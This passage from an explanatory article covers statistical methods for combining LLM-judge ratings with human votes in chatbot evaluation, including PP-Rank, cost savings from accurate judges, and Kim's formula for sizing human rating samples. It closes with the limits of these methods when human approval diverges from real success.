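Large weights make the estimate unstable, since a single vote on a rare pair can move it a lot. A good judge reduces this problem because the large weight multiplies only the gap between the vote and the judge's weighted prediction. PP-Rank can therefore give the judge a separate weight, λ<sub>a</sub>, for each pair, and rely less on the judge where it predicts votes badly.

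The researchers tested PP-Rank on ten chatbots' answers to real prompts, using 10,000 simulated votes and 30,000 prompts that only the judge rated. Under one policy for choosing which chatbots to compare, most pairs came from the current top five. With that policy, standard prediction-powered inference gave 90% intervals for the difference in scores that almost never contained the true value for at least one pair. PP-Rank's intervals contained the true value at least 88% of the time for every pair.

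PP-Rank made the intervals around the scores 19% narrower than votes alone did, and it raised the chance of recovering the exact ranking from 29% to 36%. When the policy aimed to identify the best model, PP-Rank settled which model was best in 74% of runs, compared with 52% for votes alone. However, the votes came from a reward model instead of people, and a reward model's votes may be easier for a judge to predict. The gain could be much smaller with real votes, which are less consistent.

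### The 53% saving and its limits

A better judge can also let a platform show expensive models less often without losing precision. Sargent and colleagues simulated this with four models priced from $0.07 to $40 per million tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. The saving depended heavily on how well the judge's predictions followed users' true chance of preferring each model:

| Judge's correlation with the true chance | Saving in the cost of running models |
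|---|---|
| 1.00 | 53% |
| 0.95 | 41% |
| 0.71 | 14% |
| 0.32 | 2% |
| 0 | 0.2% |

A perfect judge would therefore cut the cost of running the chatbots by 53%, with the same number of human votes.

The researchers also proved that a platform must keep showing every pair to people. Usually, four times as many battles halve the error in a pair's estimated win rate. If the chance of showing the pair falls towards zero, no well-behaved estimate can keep improving that fast, assuming the outcome of a vote on the pair is uncertain and the prompt gives no clue to it. This is true even with a judge, because the judge's error on a pair can be measured only from people's votes on that pair.

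The proof doesn't establish how many random comparisons are enough, and it allows for slower progress with fewer. A judge that reproduced every individual vote would be an exception, but no judge could do that while people sometimes change their minds about the same two answers.

### Deciding how many human ratings to buy

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows how to calculate in advance how many human ratings to collect, a number developers often choose by budget or habit. In its two-stage design, an LLM judge rates all the answers, then people rate a random selection. The developer sets each answer's chance of selection and so knows why some answers have human ratings and others don't.

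Suppose a study would need *n*\* human ratings without a judge, and the judge rates *N* answers in total, including those that people also rate. Rearranging Kim's formula gives the number of human ratings needed for the same precision:

$$n = \frac{n^*(1 - R^2)}{1 - R^2\,n^*/N}$$

*R*² is the squared correlation between human ratings and the ratings predicted from the judge's. In Kim's main example, *n*\* is 200, *R*² is 0.70 and the judge rates 2,000 answers, so 65 human ratings are enough. Having the judge rate more answers can't reduce that number below *n*\*(1 − *R*²), which is 60 in this example.

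An *R*² of 0.70 means a correlation of 0.84, which is high for ratings of open-ended answers. With a correlation of 0.6, the same study would need 133 human ratings, and with 0.3 it would need 184 instead of 200. Saving 16 ratings may still be worthwhile if each one takes a doctor half an hour.

Some types of answer need more human ratings than others. Suppose the judge rates 500 answers of each of two types, with an *R*² of 0.8 on the first and 0.3 on the second. Matching the precision of 200 human ratings then takes at least 94 human ratings, 33 on the first type and 61 on the second. Sampling both types at the same rate takes about 101. Kim found that dividing the ratings this way saved up to 12.9% when the judge was much better on one type, but only about 2% when the difference was moderate. A bad division adds far more ratings than a good one saves. Putting 150 on the first type and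 45 on the second would raise the total to 195.

The main risk is overestimating *R*². The estimate has to come from a small pilot study, which may overstate it by chance or because the pilot uses easier answers than the main study. If a developer plans for 0.70 and the true value is 0.50, the 65 ratings will give the precision of about 126 ratings instead of 200. Kim recommends planning with a low value. Another option is to collect ratings in several waves, so that early results can guide later choices. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) covers such designs.

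### When the human rating measures the wrong thing

All of these methods estimate the average rating people would give if they rated every answer. If people approve of answers that fail, the estimate will accurately measure that approval, and more ratings will make it more precise without showing that the answers fail.

The correction can discard a judge's better information. Suppose a judge with access to a shop's order records correctly rates 60% of conversations as having solved the customer's problem, both in the rated sample and in the rest. Customers approve of 80% of the conversations in the sample. Because the judge's two averages are equal, the formula returns 0.80 whatever the weight. It treats the 20-point gap as the judge's error, although the gap consists of failures that customers didn't notice.

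Careless ratings have a similar effect. Random clicks pull the human average towards 50%, and the method then shifts even a perfect judge's average in the same direction. Kim acknowledges that the design treats human ratings as the standard and doesn't deal with inconsistent or unreliable raters.

The remedy is to change what the sample measures, since *Y* in the formula doesn't have to be an opinion. For a shop's chatbot, staff could check 200 randomly chosen orders and use the results in place of satisfaction ratings. For advice that takes time to work, a developer could contact a random sample of users a week later and ask whether the problem was solved. These measurements take more effort to collect than clicks, which makes the judge's ratings more valuable.
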